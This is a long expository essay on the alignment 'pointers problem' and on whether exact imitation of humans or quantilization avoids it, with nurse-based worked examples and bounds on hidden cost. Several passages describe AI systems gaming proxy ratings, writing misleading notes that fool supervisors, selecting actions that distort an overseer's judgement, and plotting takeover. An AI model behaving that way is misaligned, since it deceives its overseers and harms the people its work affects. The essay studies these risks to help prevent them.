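# Imitating humans, exactly or by quantilization, as a way around the pointers problem

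## What is the pointers problem, and what would count as avoiding it?

AI alignment aims to get AI systems to do what people want. The pointers problem is how to specify which things in the world, or in an AI's model of it, correspond to the things people value. People care about things they infer and never observe, such as a stranger's happiness, and they understand these things through their own model of the world. An AI's model may be different and may contain nothing that corresponds to them. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) calls this the "primary conceptual barrier to alignment" and allows one major exception, an AI that purely mimics humans.

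An AI that only copies what a person would do seems to need no statement of what the person values. A quantilizer, which samples its actions from the better part of a distribution of human-like actions, also seems at first not to need one. Whether either design can really do without one depends on what exactly the pointers problem is.

### Values over things nobody observes

A world model is an agent's internal account of what exists and how one thing affects another, which the agent uses to predict its observations. Some variables in the model are observable, such as the light reaching an eye. The others are latent, meaning that the agent infers them and never directly observes them. Trees, cars and other people's moods are latent. So are atoms, since you can't tell from a video of a tree where each of its atoms is. A utility function assigns a number to each way the world might be, with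 higher numbers for better worlds.

Wentworth models a person as having a world model, which is a graph of variables X linked by cause and effect, and a utility function u(X). The person picks the action a with the highest expected utility, E[u(X) | do(a)]. Most of the inputs to u are latent, so the person works only with the expectation under their own model and may never learn the value of u itself. Someone who hopes that a friend missing for ten years is living happily has a preference of this kind. So does someone who pays a company to etch a name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. The customer wants the name to be there, even though they might never find out if the company left it off.

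Suppose an AI tries to learn a person's preferences by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is under way in an obscure country. The pictures do not show it, so the person ranks that world the same as a similar one without a genocide. The pictures of a few other worlds include news photographs of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. An AI that fits these rankings may conclude that the person objects to mass graves appearing in the news. It has learned what changes the person's estimate of utility, but the person cares about the utility itself.

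The natural repair, aiming the AI at u(X) instead of the estimate, is hard, as Wentworth's example of ghosts shows. Suppose a person wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. Ghosts don't exist, so u takes an input that exists only in the person's model. Talk of "actually satisfying" the preference is therefore what programmers call a type error, because it gives a function the wrong kind of input. The true inputs can't be the complete physical state of the world either, because people had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields. This leaves the AI's designers with a dilemma, since the AI may predict badly if it uses the human's model, but the utility function may have no meaning in a better one.

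Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures does not remove the difficulty. People cannot work out all the consequences of an action, their models of the world may be wrong, and some actions may not fit into those models at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model.

Behaviour does not reveal the values either. If u is a sum of terms f(Xᵢ) and a decision affects only X₃, the person needs to compare only f(X₃) across the options. Most people's choices have no predictable effect on a given stranger in Mumbai, so those choices don't show how much they value that stranger's happiness. An AI that tries to learn their values needs this missing information. An imitator only has to reproduce their choices, so it can do without the information, at least while it faces the same choices they did.

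Many latent variables, unlike ghosts, correspond to something in the world. The concept of a tree picks out a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and even an alien with a very different world model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. The problem is to say when a latent variable corresponds to something outside the model, and what it corresponds to.

### Changing models and learning users

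de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had described a close relative of this problem for a single agent that replaces its own ontology, meaning the set of things its model treats as existing. His example is an agent schooled in classical physics, whose goal is to hold a region of space at a certain temperature. The programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its goal loses its footing.

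De Blanc's remedy was a map φ from states of the new model to probability distributions over states of the old one, chosen so that each model could simulate the other as closely as possible. Composing the old utility function with φ then gives a utility for every new state. In his test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions and discovers that the corridor has five. The computed map sends the new right-hand end to the old one, as common sense suggests. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large ontologies. He also considered defining utility over the agent's sensory inputs, which do not change with the model, but found this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and sensory inputs are only a proxy for it.

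Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, noted the similarity to de Blanc's work in a review of Wentworth's post. Her main complaint was that Wentworth gives the user a fixed world model, although real users learn. She prefers to treat the user's model as a prior, a probability distribution over many hypotheses. In her sketch, the user starts with a loose model of what exists, and the reward r is defined on states of that model. Each detailed hypothesis comes with an interpretation map ι that takes each of its states s to a state ι(s) of the loose model, so the reward r(ι(s)) is defined whichever hypothesis is true. This explains how someone can value latent variables without yet knowing the correct physics. However, it requires the loose model to stay fixed permanently, and it doesn't explain how to find out what a real person's loose model contains.

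Kosoy also points out that the AI should share the user's prior as well as the user's utility function, or its plans will look irrational to the user. But if the user already acts almost optimally by that prior, it is unclear how the AI could do better. Her answer is that the AI has different channels for acting and observing, including access to a programmable computer. The question is harder to answer for an imitator, because it aims to reproduce the user's actions.

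### Several problems under one name

Readers of Wentworth's post took different issues to be the main one, and Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separated them. In the background stands Goodhart's law, which Demski takes to mean that an approximate value function is almost never good enough once something optimizes it hard. Against that background he lists five problems:

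- Amplified values. People cannot evaluate options well enough for an AI simply to optimize their evaluations, so someone has to say what it would mean to evaluate them better.
- Compressed pointers. Designers cannot write human values out in full. They need a small amount of information, such as a loss function, that directs a system to learn them.
- Identifiability. Many combinations of values and beliefs fit the same behaviour. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that a preference for simple explanations does not help, and can leave a learner with exactly reversed values.
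- Ontology mismatch. Even a perfect copy of someone's values uses that person's concepts, which the AI may lack. Demski reads Wentworth's post as mainly about this.
- Manipulation. An AI that is still uncertain about human values may do well by its objective if it changes those values into ones that are easier to satisfy.

Demski illustrates ontology mismatch with depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. Suppose humans wanted to eliminate depression but could not hold this detailed picture in mind, while their AI had the detailed picture but no variable called "depression". It would be bad if the AI convinced people they were cured, or if it fell back on the cruder human model and wasted what it knows. Demski suggests that the AI should use models that, in the humans' own judgment, track what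 they care about. People already trust experts in this way, as when a patient believes that a distinguished psychiatrist can judge degrees of depression better than the patient can.

The original ghost example looks harmless, because if there are no ghosts, there is nobody to make happy. Demski also gave a revised version, in which a community's whole morality, from honesty to not murdering relatives, rests on pleasing the ghosts of its ancestors. Members who learned the truth might keep the rules and drop the explanation, or drop everything the ghosts had justified, and they would not trust their own first reaction. A comment on Demski's post objects that most of a person's values do not depend on any one variable like this, so a person who loses it goes on protecting their family much as before. The objection seems right about ghosts but is less reassuring about happiness, on which much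 of ordinary morality does depend.

Demski says the framing assumes an interest in value learning, which not every approach relies on. He thinks approaches without human modelling deserve more attention. Imitation falls between value learning and those approaches, because it needs a model of a person's behaviour but not of their values.

### How far apart are the models?

The problem would matter less if different minds reliably arrived at the same concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) argues that they largely do. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have already picked out most of the candidate meanings. Neural networks appear to contain representations of human concepts, and researchers can often merge separately trained networks.

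Their paper examines when agreement between agents is guaranteed rather than accidental. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable that fully explains the connection between the parts, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers can be determined from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. This condition is necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, and Alice's would then have to be a function of it. It is sufficient because any latent that explains the connection between the parts must contain all the information present in both. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly qualifies, because it can be determined from any sizeable chunk of the gas and distant chunks are otherwise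 unrelated. The result is also robust to small errors in the conditions.

This weakens the premise that an AI would have nothing corresponding to human values, without removing it. Natural latents do not always exist, and Wentworth and Lorell's examples are gases, coins, dice and random processes, none of which people value for their own sake. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes the shortage of good examples and the hand-waving in connecting the mathematics to them. Even if an AI has a matching concept, creating a pointer to it still requires the designers to find the concept and make the AI's objective refer to it.

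### The vocabulary of imitation

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives a toy example that can illustrate the definitions. An employee of an expensive travel agency handles restaurant requests from three fussy clients. For each request, she sends her colleagues four yes-or-no answers: whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian dishes, have a Michelin star, serve unfamiliar local specialities, and look good on Instagram. She works by intuition and could not write down the probabilities behind her choices.

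A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action after each possible history. Her policy might specify a Michelin star for the first client two times in three. Imitation learning means learning a policy from a record of someone's actions, with no reward signal. A program that is trained on her past answers and sends answers in the same proportions is an imitator, and she is its demonstrator, the person it copies. Imitation is exact if the program acts with the same probabilities as she does after every history. Cohen and colleagues distinguish imitation from inferring a demonstrator's goals and then pursuing them. Her goal might be contented clients.

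The base distribution is the trusted distribution of human or human-like actions from which a quantilizer samples. In the example, it consists of the sixteen possible sets of answers, each weighted by how likely she is to send it. A learned imitator can supply this distribution in place of the person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) compares the person and the imitator as references for an optimizer that is penalized for deviating from them.

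KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, averaged over outcomes: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). If the employee asks for a star with probability 2/3 and the imitator with probability 1/3, KL(imitator‖employee) is a third of a bit. If she always asks for a star and the imitator sometimes does not, it is infinite.

Realizability is the assumption that the true process, here the demonstrator's policy, is among the learner's hypotheses. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) adopts it as a standard assumption. In the toy case, each hypothesis is a list of twelve probabilities, each equal to 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 531,441 hypotheses, one of which matches the employee's policy. If she had asked for a star half the time, none would have been correct. Kosoy, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), said that having no correct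 hypothesis is the usual situation, because the real world is more complex than any model could capture.

### Three tests for an escape

A design that leaves human values out of one part can still depend on them in another, so we should check more than one part before concluding that it avoids the pointers problem.

The objective test is whether the training objective mentions human latent variables. A designer can check this by writing down the objective and listing its inputs. Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, passes, because the basic form described by Foster and colleagues minimizes the number of recorded situations in which the learner's action differs from the expert's. But the test is easy to pass. The AI that learned to keep genocides out of the news also passes, since its inputs were pictures and rankings.

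The safety-argument test is whether the reasons for trusting the finished agent depend on those variables. The picture-ranking AI fails this test, because it is safe only if worlds that look good to people are also good in the ways people care about. Imitation can be defended with a different kind of argument. Foster and colleagues judge an imitator by a reward that it never observes, and their guarantees hold for any reward whose total stays within a fixed range. Such an argument covers whatever people value, within that range, without identifying it. It still depends on the assumption that the demonstrator's own conduct is acceptable, but people make that judgement, and the AI need not represent it.

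The new-situations test is whether the agent's behaviour depends on human latent variables under distribution shift, when the situations it acts in differ from those it learned from. Many policies agree with any finite record but disagree beyond it. A program that has learned the employee's proportions and one that has learned what keeps her clients content might send similar answers for years, then send different ones when a client develops an allergy. Another comment on Demski's post makes the general point that training based only on outputs cannot distinguish a model that has learned the intended concept from one that has modelled the process producing the feedback. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) applies a similar worry to language models. Their training text contains no examples of a superintelligent AI, so a model made superintelligent by further training has to extrapolate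 how such a system would behave, and the extrapolation may not lead to what humanity would want on reflection.

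## Does an exact imitator ever need to refer to human latent variables?

An imitator's training objective is short enough to check symbol by symbol. The learner receives a record of what the demonstrator observed and did. Write aₜ for the action at step t, and hₜ for the history, meaning every observation and action before that step. The learner looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ),

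the total log-probability of the recorded actions. A policy scores well if it gave high probability to what the person went on to do. The demonstrator's own policy has the best expected score, and any other policy falls short of it by the KL divergence KL(demonstrator‖imitator), summed over the steps. Exact imitation is therefore the optimum. The inputs are recorded actions and recorded histories, and nothing in the formula stands for happiness, pain or any other latent variable.

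Bayesian versions add only a prior over policies. *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (2019) multiplies the probabilities of all the demonstrated actions to get a likelihood, then combines it with a prior that favours policies built from fewer and simpler programs. Cohen and colleagues also weight each candidate policy by its posterior probability given the history. The prior does not come from the record, but it depends on the complexity of programs, not on what people value.

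Imitation is a common objective. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano did much of the early work on imitation as a route to safety, in blog posts hosted on the website Arbital. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) pointed out that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators. More recently, *Foom & Doom 2* credits imitative learning with most of the competence of today's language models, and with making it easy for developers to get helpful and honest behaviour from them.

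### A nurse and two predictors

Suppose a nurse visits patients after surgery and decides whether to give each one a dose of painkiller. She cannot observe pain, so she looks at the patient's face, forms a belief about whether the patient is in pain, and acts on that belief. The record shows only whether the patient grimaced and whether she gave the dose. She gives it with probability 0.7 after a grimace and 0.3 otherwise.

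One predictor of her behaviour has a variable for her belief. The probability that she believes the patient is in pain is 0.75 after a grimace and 0.25 without one. She gives the dose with probability 0.9 if she believes it and 0.1 if she doesn't. The predicted probability that she gives the dose is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 after a grimace, and 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3 without one.

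Another predictor has no variable for pain or for beliefs about it. Its hidden variable is whether the nurse notices a grimace, which she does with probability 0.8 when there is one. If she notices it, she gives the dose with probability 0.8. Otherwise she gives it as routine with probability 0.3. The probability of a dose is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7 after a grimace and 0.3 without one.

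Suppose that in a record of twenty visits, ten patients grimaced and seven of them got the dose, while ten did not grimace and three of them got it. Both predictors score 14 log₂ 0.7 + 6 log₂ 0.3, or about −17.6 bits. A predictor that always answers 0.5 scores −20. A table with the entries 0.7 and 0.3 and no hidden variable also scores −17.6. More data of the same kind would never distinguish the two predictors and the table from one another, and the imitation objective gives the designer no reason to distinguish them. Their predictions could differ when the situation changes, for instance if a patient's face is bandaged.

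An imitator may still have an internal representation of what people care about. If the nurse's beliefs about pain explain her responses to hundreds of different cues, a compact predictor of her behaviour will probably contain something like those beliefs. But the designer does not have to find that variable or connect it to anything.

Exact imitation does require the agent to sample its actions from the predicted probabilities. The agent in *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* takes the most probable action instead. On this ward, it would treat every patient who grimaced and nobody else. That might be better nursing, but it differs from the nurse's policy, so a safety argument that relies on matching her probabilities would not cover it.

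### Inferring what the nurse wants

The main alternative is goal inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI infers a utility function from behaviour and then optimizes it. For the nurse, the function would need an input for pain or something equivalent. The AI would also need a theory of her mistakes. She withheld the dose from three of the ten patients who grimaced, perhaps because she overlooked them, because she worried about side effects, or because she thinks mild pain is acceptable. The AI would treat patients differently under each explanation, and it cannot tell from her behaviour alone which is right. An imitator would withhold the dose from three in ten such patients without having to infer why she did.

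Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" shows how much harder it is to infer what a person wants than to imitate them. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, on Arbital, he grants the AI unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. An imitator would only have to look up the right entry, but goal inference requires finding any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open, and still very tough even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy universe.

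The difficulty is in modelling the person's mistakes. Christiano observed that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther", even though a more accurate model is ordinarily a better one. To do better than the person, an AI needs to know which parts of the person's behaviour to discard. The error models used at the time were simple, such as random noise in the observations or random choices with a bias towards better actions. Christiano doubted that describing how people really depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be easier than describing all of their behaviour.

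An algorithm can use a reward function and still be close to plain imitation. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* discusses an example, a method that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004. One component finds a "reward function" that separates the expert's behaviour from every strategy the learner has tried so far. Another then searches for a strategy that this function classifies as the expert's. The function need not match the expert's real goals.

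### Copying does not search for what looks good

An AI that optimizes human ratings considers many possible actions and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. Even a perfect model of human judgement would not make this safe, because the options that look best to people are not always the best ones. Demski calls this the siren worlds problem. Searching through many options makes it worse. Among a million possible reports on the state of a ward, the highest-rated one may well rank first because of flaws that no reader can detect.

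An exact imitator performs no such search. Suppose that a certain misleading note would convince any supervisor that every patient is comfortable, and that the nurse would write it with probability one in a million. The imitator writes it with the same probability, however highly supervisors would rate it. A rating optimizer writes the note whenever it finds it and no other note rates higher. Ratings affect the imitator only through their effect on the nurse. If she shades her notes to please her supervisor, the imitator will too, but no more often than she does. Greater ability makes the imitator match her more closely, rather than making it better at finding persuasive notes, as it would for the optimizer.

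This argument depends on the agent sampling from a known distribution of human actions. In a comment on one of Christiano's Arbital posts, Ryan Carey accepted that actions close to the human distribution might be good enough, but warned that an agent that optimizes instead could still reach extreme options that nobody foresaw, with catastrophic results.

The imitator inherits the person's ignorance. People act on their own estimates, so a copy misses whatever they miss. Suppose 100 patients do not grimace, but 40 of them are in pain. If the nurse cannot tell which, and treats 30 per cent of those in pain and 30 per cent of the rest, she leaves 28 of the 40 in pain. The copy also leaves 28 in pain on average, and further training only brings it closer to her rate. Similarly, a copy of someone who has never heard of a distant genocide will do nothing about it.

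This is less bad than it could be, because a copy has no incentive to move harm to places where nobody looks. In the same post, Christiano notes that such agents have only as much foresight as their users, and suggests that this is partly why they are robust. But copying can spread a blind spot. Michael Cohen's post *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes running very many human imitations at much faster than human speed. A thousand copies of one nurse would all overlook the same things, some of which a different nurse might catch.

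### Early proposals

In Christiano's first version, from 2012, the copy of a person served to define a goal. Someone would put a person in a box, record everything that went in and out, and take "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior". The AI's goal would then depend on what the modelled person would decide in a favourable environment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the arrangement the "crypt". In a comment on *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano later wrote that newer schemes had mostly superseded the modelling part and that the box had never been necessary.

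His next proposal, the approval-directed agent, applied human judgement to individual actions. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly its human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh never has to write down a utility function over the future.

Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* explains the advantage with an example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To reward an AI for choosing well, a person only needs to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given what the AI knows. Judging a future that lasts billions of years would take far more reflection.

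Hugh still has to rate with care. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and thinks Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur drives across, since crossing is 99 per cent likely to be the best action. Christiano proposed that Hugh reward the action that is best given what Arthur knows, and penalize a wrong crossing much more than excessive caution. Hugh's ratings therefore have to reflect how bad a collapse would be compared with a delay. An imitator would get the same information from how a careful driver behaves at bridges that might collapse.

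Approval-direction lets an agent take actions that Hugh would approve of but would never have thought of. However, it also brings back the search for highly rated actions. Christiano acknowledged that if Hugh rates real proposals, the agent may select actions that distort his judgement as soon as he views them. He also acknowledged that some safety researchers thought this problem ruled out the approach.

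Demski later made a related suggestion, policy approval, in which an AI tries to follow a policy that humans expect to accomplish good things. People could expect this without being convinced that the AI tracks the truth about each variable they care about. The AI might even drop a concept such as "depression" if people's own standards for revising concepts supported this. But these expectations are estimates, and an AI that searches all possible policies for the one with the highest estimate could find one that people wrongly expect to do well. Imitation avoids this search because it copies a policy that someone already follows.

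Christiano called the plain imitator a copycat. Its main attraction, according to Arbital's *Against mimicry*, is that it never does anything its user wouldn't do, so it won't plot to take over the world unless the user would. Christiano still thought it seriously flawed, because most realistic machines cannot copy a person exactly.

His example is a human who stacks blocks in 3 seconds in 95 per cent of trials and knocks the pile over in the rest. A robot can fail in the same way, but it needs 10 seconds to succeed. If it always fails, it matches the human 5 per cent of the time, and KL(robot‖human) is log₂(1/0.05), about 4.3 bits. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the human never does that. By this measure, the robot imitates the human best by failing every time. A designer who prefers slow success must use the fact that the human wanted the blocks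 stacked. An inexact imitator may therefore need information about goals that an exact one does not.

Cohen replied in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?* that a good approximation to Bayesian prediction should suffice. Such an approximation minimizes the divergence in the other direction, KL(human‖imitator), and so learns as much of what a human does as it can. This reply works better for typing than for stacking blocks. A program can produce any keystroke a person can, but no policy available to this robot ever stacks the blocks in 3 seconds, so KL(human‖robot) is infinite for every policy and can't be used to choose between them.

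Christiano's own fix was to have the human make the task easier to copy. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Hugh always completes the task but tries to pass for Arthur, while Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. An AI called Eva guesses which is which. Hugh would presumably learn to stack the blocks slowly. Only Hugh aims at a result in the world, so only he needs to know what the task is for. But the scheme achieves only what both can do in the same way, so it cannot produce any movement if Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling.

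### The pointer that remains

An exact imitator does not need a pointer to anyone's values, but its designer still has to specify whose behaviour it copies and under what conditions. This involves four choices:

- Which person. The demonstrator could be one nurse or a group. *Just Imitate Humans?* suggests recording several people who share a house and a computer, ideally "happy humans who earnestly try to follow instructions", and learning the policy of the whole group.
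- Which channel. In that set-up, keystrokes are the actions and everything the people see or hear between them is an observation. For a robot, Christiano suggested on Arbital that the person operate it by remote control, so that the human's outputs have the same format as the AI's. A poor choice of channel changes what the imitator learns. A log of drugs taken from a cabinet does not show which patients received them, and a copy trained on it learns to open the cabinet.
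- In what state. A nurse may act differently at the start of a shift and after twelve hours. For approval, Christiano proposed on Arbital to use what he would say after a few hours at his desk under completely normal conditions.
- With what information. The person may observe things that the AI cannot.

Christiano thought prediction would deal with the last of these, since the AI can predict the person's behaviour from its own sensor readings. It can, but an imitator that is exact relative to its own record can still give worse care than the person it copies. Suppose half of a nurse's patients grimace, and she treats 70 per cent of those who do and 30 per cent of the others. If the AI reads only her charts, which don't mention faces, the correct prediction is a 0.5 chance of treatment for every patient. A copy that samples from this prediction gives as many doses as she does, but it treats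 half of the patients who grimace and half of those who don't.

Even so, this pointer seems much easier to supply than a pointer to values. The designer creates most of it by choosing a person and installing a recorder, and does not have to express "the nurse" in the AI's concepts. Approval-direction is more demanding in its abstract form. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano accepted that a formal version would need definitions of "the user" and "upon reflection". He connected defining the user with ontology identification, which is close to the original pointers problem, and called defining reflection a tricky philosophical problem. He preferred supervised learning, where a real person supplies the judgements. Imitation does not need a definition of "upon reflection", because it copies what the person did.

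Mistakes about a person are also easier to detect than mistakes about values. In the comments on *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano responded to the worry that a slightly wrong simulation of a mind would be useless. He argued that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model soon makes bad predictions and observation can rule it out. By contrast, an error about how much the nurse values a stranger's happiness might never affect a prediction.

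The recording channel is the weak point, because the training objective refers directly to the record and only indirectly to the person. If someone else uses the keyboard, their actions become training data. Christiano raised this problem for approval-directed agents, and added that an agent might change its behaviour as soon as it expected the false data to appear. *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes freezing the policy after a fixed number of interactions, so people need to guard the keyboard only during recording.

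The learner, too, has to identify the channel. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend advanced imitation learners against several arguments that they would cause human extinction. In one reply, they note that a full explanation of a set of human actions must include how the Earth works and where on Earth the data come from. Including the location makes every such explanation more complex. But the designer doesn't have to write the location into the objective, since an explanation with the wrong location would usually predict the wrong actions.

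### Does imitation only change the task?

One might object that none of this solves the pointers problem, since a copy of the nurse has no instruction to relieve pain. It does what she does, and its designers have stopped asking for more. Christiano considered a similar objection to approval-direction, that it merely hides the hard problems inside the agent or in the definition of approval. He replied on Arbital that the remaining problems are real but differ from those of designing a rational agent with the right goals, and call for different research.

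In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen defended imitation more bluntly. To him, complaining that an imitator should just solve the task amounted to wishing for safe artificial general intelligence. He agreed that more capable designs would be better if someone could show they were safe. Until then, a changed task may be good enough for a particular purpose, which for him was preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI. Whether imitators could do that depends on their abilities.

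The objection describes imitation correctly, but how much it matters depends on what people want from the AI. A hospital that wants another nurse as good as this one loses little by imitating her, because her concept of pain already guides the actions the AI copies. If the hospital wants fewer than 28 of those 40 patients left in pain, imitating her will not help. For that, someone has to specify that the AI should reduce pain, and the AI needs a way to detect pain in patients whose faces don't show it.

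Leaving values out also has a drawback when human performance is enough. The objective adds up log-probabilities without weighting them by importance, so it treats the nurse's choice of words in a note the same as her choice of dose. One commenter on Cohen's post worried that an imitator would waste resources on human quirks, whereas an agent with a goal would model people only in as much detail as the goal required. Cohen had argued that an imitator needs to model people only in the situations they actually meet, while a planner must also consider how they would respond to actions it never takes. That reduces the number of situations to model, but the imitator still has no guide to which details matter within each one. To supply one, the designer would have to specify some of what people care about.

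## What does a quantilizer guarantee without knowing what people care about?

To improve on the nurse it copies, an AI needs a way to rank actions, but any score a designer can write down will leave out things people care about. A quantilizer uses such a score but limits how far the score can shift its behavior from what a person would do. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer.

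### How a quantilizer chooses

A q-quantilizer needs a base distribution, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and a proxy utility, an imperfect stated score for ranking actions. It samples from the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution, in proportion to their base probabilities. If the person takes action a with probability p(a), and a lies inside the top fraction, the quantilizer takes it with probability p(a)/q. An action on the boundary gets the remaining probability, and lower-ranked actions get none.

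Suppose the nurse writes a plan for each patient's first night after surgery, and the hospital gives higher scores to plans that lead to fewer complaints of pain.

| Plan | Chance that the nurse writes it | Proxy score | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy sedation | 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| Regular doses with checks | 0.19 | 8 | 0 |
| Doses on request | 0.50 | 5 | 0 |
| Doses only after repeated complaints | 0.30 | 2 | 0 |

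Heavy sedation gets the best score because a barely conscious patient doesn't complain. It can also stop a patient's breathing, which the score doesn't measure. A maximizer would heavily sedate every patient. A 0.1-quantilizer does so with probability 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 and otherwise gives regular doses with checks. Its average score is 8.2, compared with 4.72 for the nurse.

With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the person exactly. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action the person might ever take. In this example, it always takes that action once q reaches 0.01.

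### The bound on hidden cost

Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of the action, meaning harm that the proxy utility leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Let k be the average hidden cost when the person acts, so k = Σ p(a)c(a). Then

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action a, and therefore

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a) = k/q.

The first line follows from the definition of a quantilizer. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over the actions gives the second. In MIRI's terms, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times.

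The proof works for any c that is never negative. The cost can depend on pain that a patient hides, the happiness of a stranger in another country, or any other latent variable. Nobody has to write c down, and the AI doesn't have to predict it or have a concept that matches it. If we calculated one version of c from the nurse's own beliefs about pain and another from a future theory of pain that she would not understand, the bound would hold for both, each with its own k. Ontology mismatch, the part of the pointers problem that concerns differing concepts, therefore doesn't affect this argument.

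Suppose k = 0.001 and q = 0.01. The quantilizer's average hidden cost is then at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. If the only hidden cost is a disaster that counts as 1, the person causes it once in a thousand decisions, and the quantilizer causes it at most once in ten. If the disaster is instead a thousand times as bad and the person causes it once in a million decisions, k is still 0.001, and the quantilizer causes it at most once in ten thousand.

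A one-in-ten chance of disaster is high, but it is an upper bound. The quantilizer reaches it only if all the hidden harm lies in the top-scoring 1 per cent of the person's actions. If harm is unrelated to the score, the quantilizer causes no more harm on average than the person does. However, the bound applies to a single decision by an agent that samples from the person's true distribution. It weakens if the agent makes repeated decisions or samples from a learned distribution instead.

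### Why no other strategy has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility of any strategy that keeps the average hidden cost to at most 1/q times the person's average, whatever the hidden cost turns out to be.

The proof uses an imaginary opponent who sees the strategy and then chooses how much hidden harm each action does. If the strategy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the person does, the opponent can put all the harm on that action, and the strategy then does more than 1/q times as much harm as the person. To prevent this, a strategy must keep the probability of each action a at or below p(a)/q, where p(a) is the probability that the person takes it. Quantilization gets the most proxy utility under this cap by raising the probability of the action with the highest proxy utility to its cap, then the next highest,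 and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

The theorem shows that anyone who wants a higher score with the same protection needs more information. They could, for instance, learn which actions tend to be harmful or let a person veto plans before the AI carries them out, but both options require some human judgement about harm. The theorem does not show that quantilizers are safe or useful enough.

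The proof also shows why a quantilizer chooses at random instead of always taking some good but unremarkable action. An AI that always gave regular doses would take that action about five times as often as the nurse, which is harmless here. But if the plans are long documents, the nurse might have only a one-in-a-billion chance of writing any particular text. An AI that always wrote the same text would be a billion times as likely to produce it, so the proof would give no useful bound. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, applies this point to agents that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy utility and resemblance to a person. With a continuous range of actions, the harm that their proxy misses has no upper limit.

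We can also understand quantilization as a response to Goodhart's law. Suppose the proxy utility is a good estimate of the true utility on average over the person's actions, but may be far too high for a few rare ones. An agent that wants the highest guaranteed true utility under the worst errors this allows should quantilize with some value of q. It should do nothing if even the best guarantee is worse than doing nothing.

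On the ward, k is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. If scores and hidden harm are measured in the same units, the guaranteed total is the average score minus the largest possible hidden harm.

| q | Average score | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 4.72 | 0.1 | 4.62 |
| 0.2 | 8.1 | 0.5 | 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 1 | 7.2 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The best of these is q = 0.2, because regular doses with checks are both fairly common and much better than what the nurse usually does. Without a plan like this, imitation may have the best guarantee, because reducing q from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the possible hidden cost by 100, and few proxy utilities would improve enough to compensate.

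### Sampling several actions and keeping the best

*Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But a program can approximate one by drawing n actions from the base distribution and keeping the one with the highest proxy utility. Developers of language models often use this method, called best-of-n sampling. Their proxy utility is usually a reward model, a network trained to predict the quality of a response.

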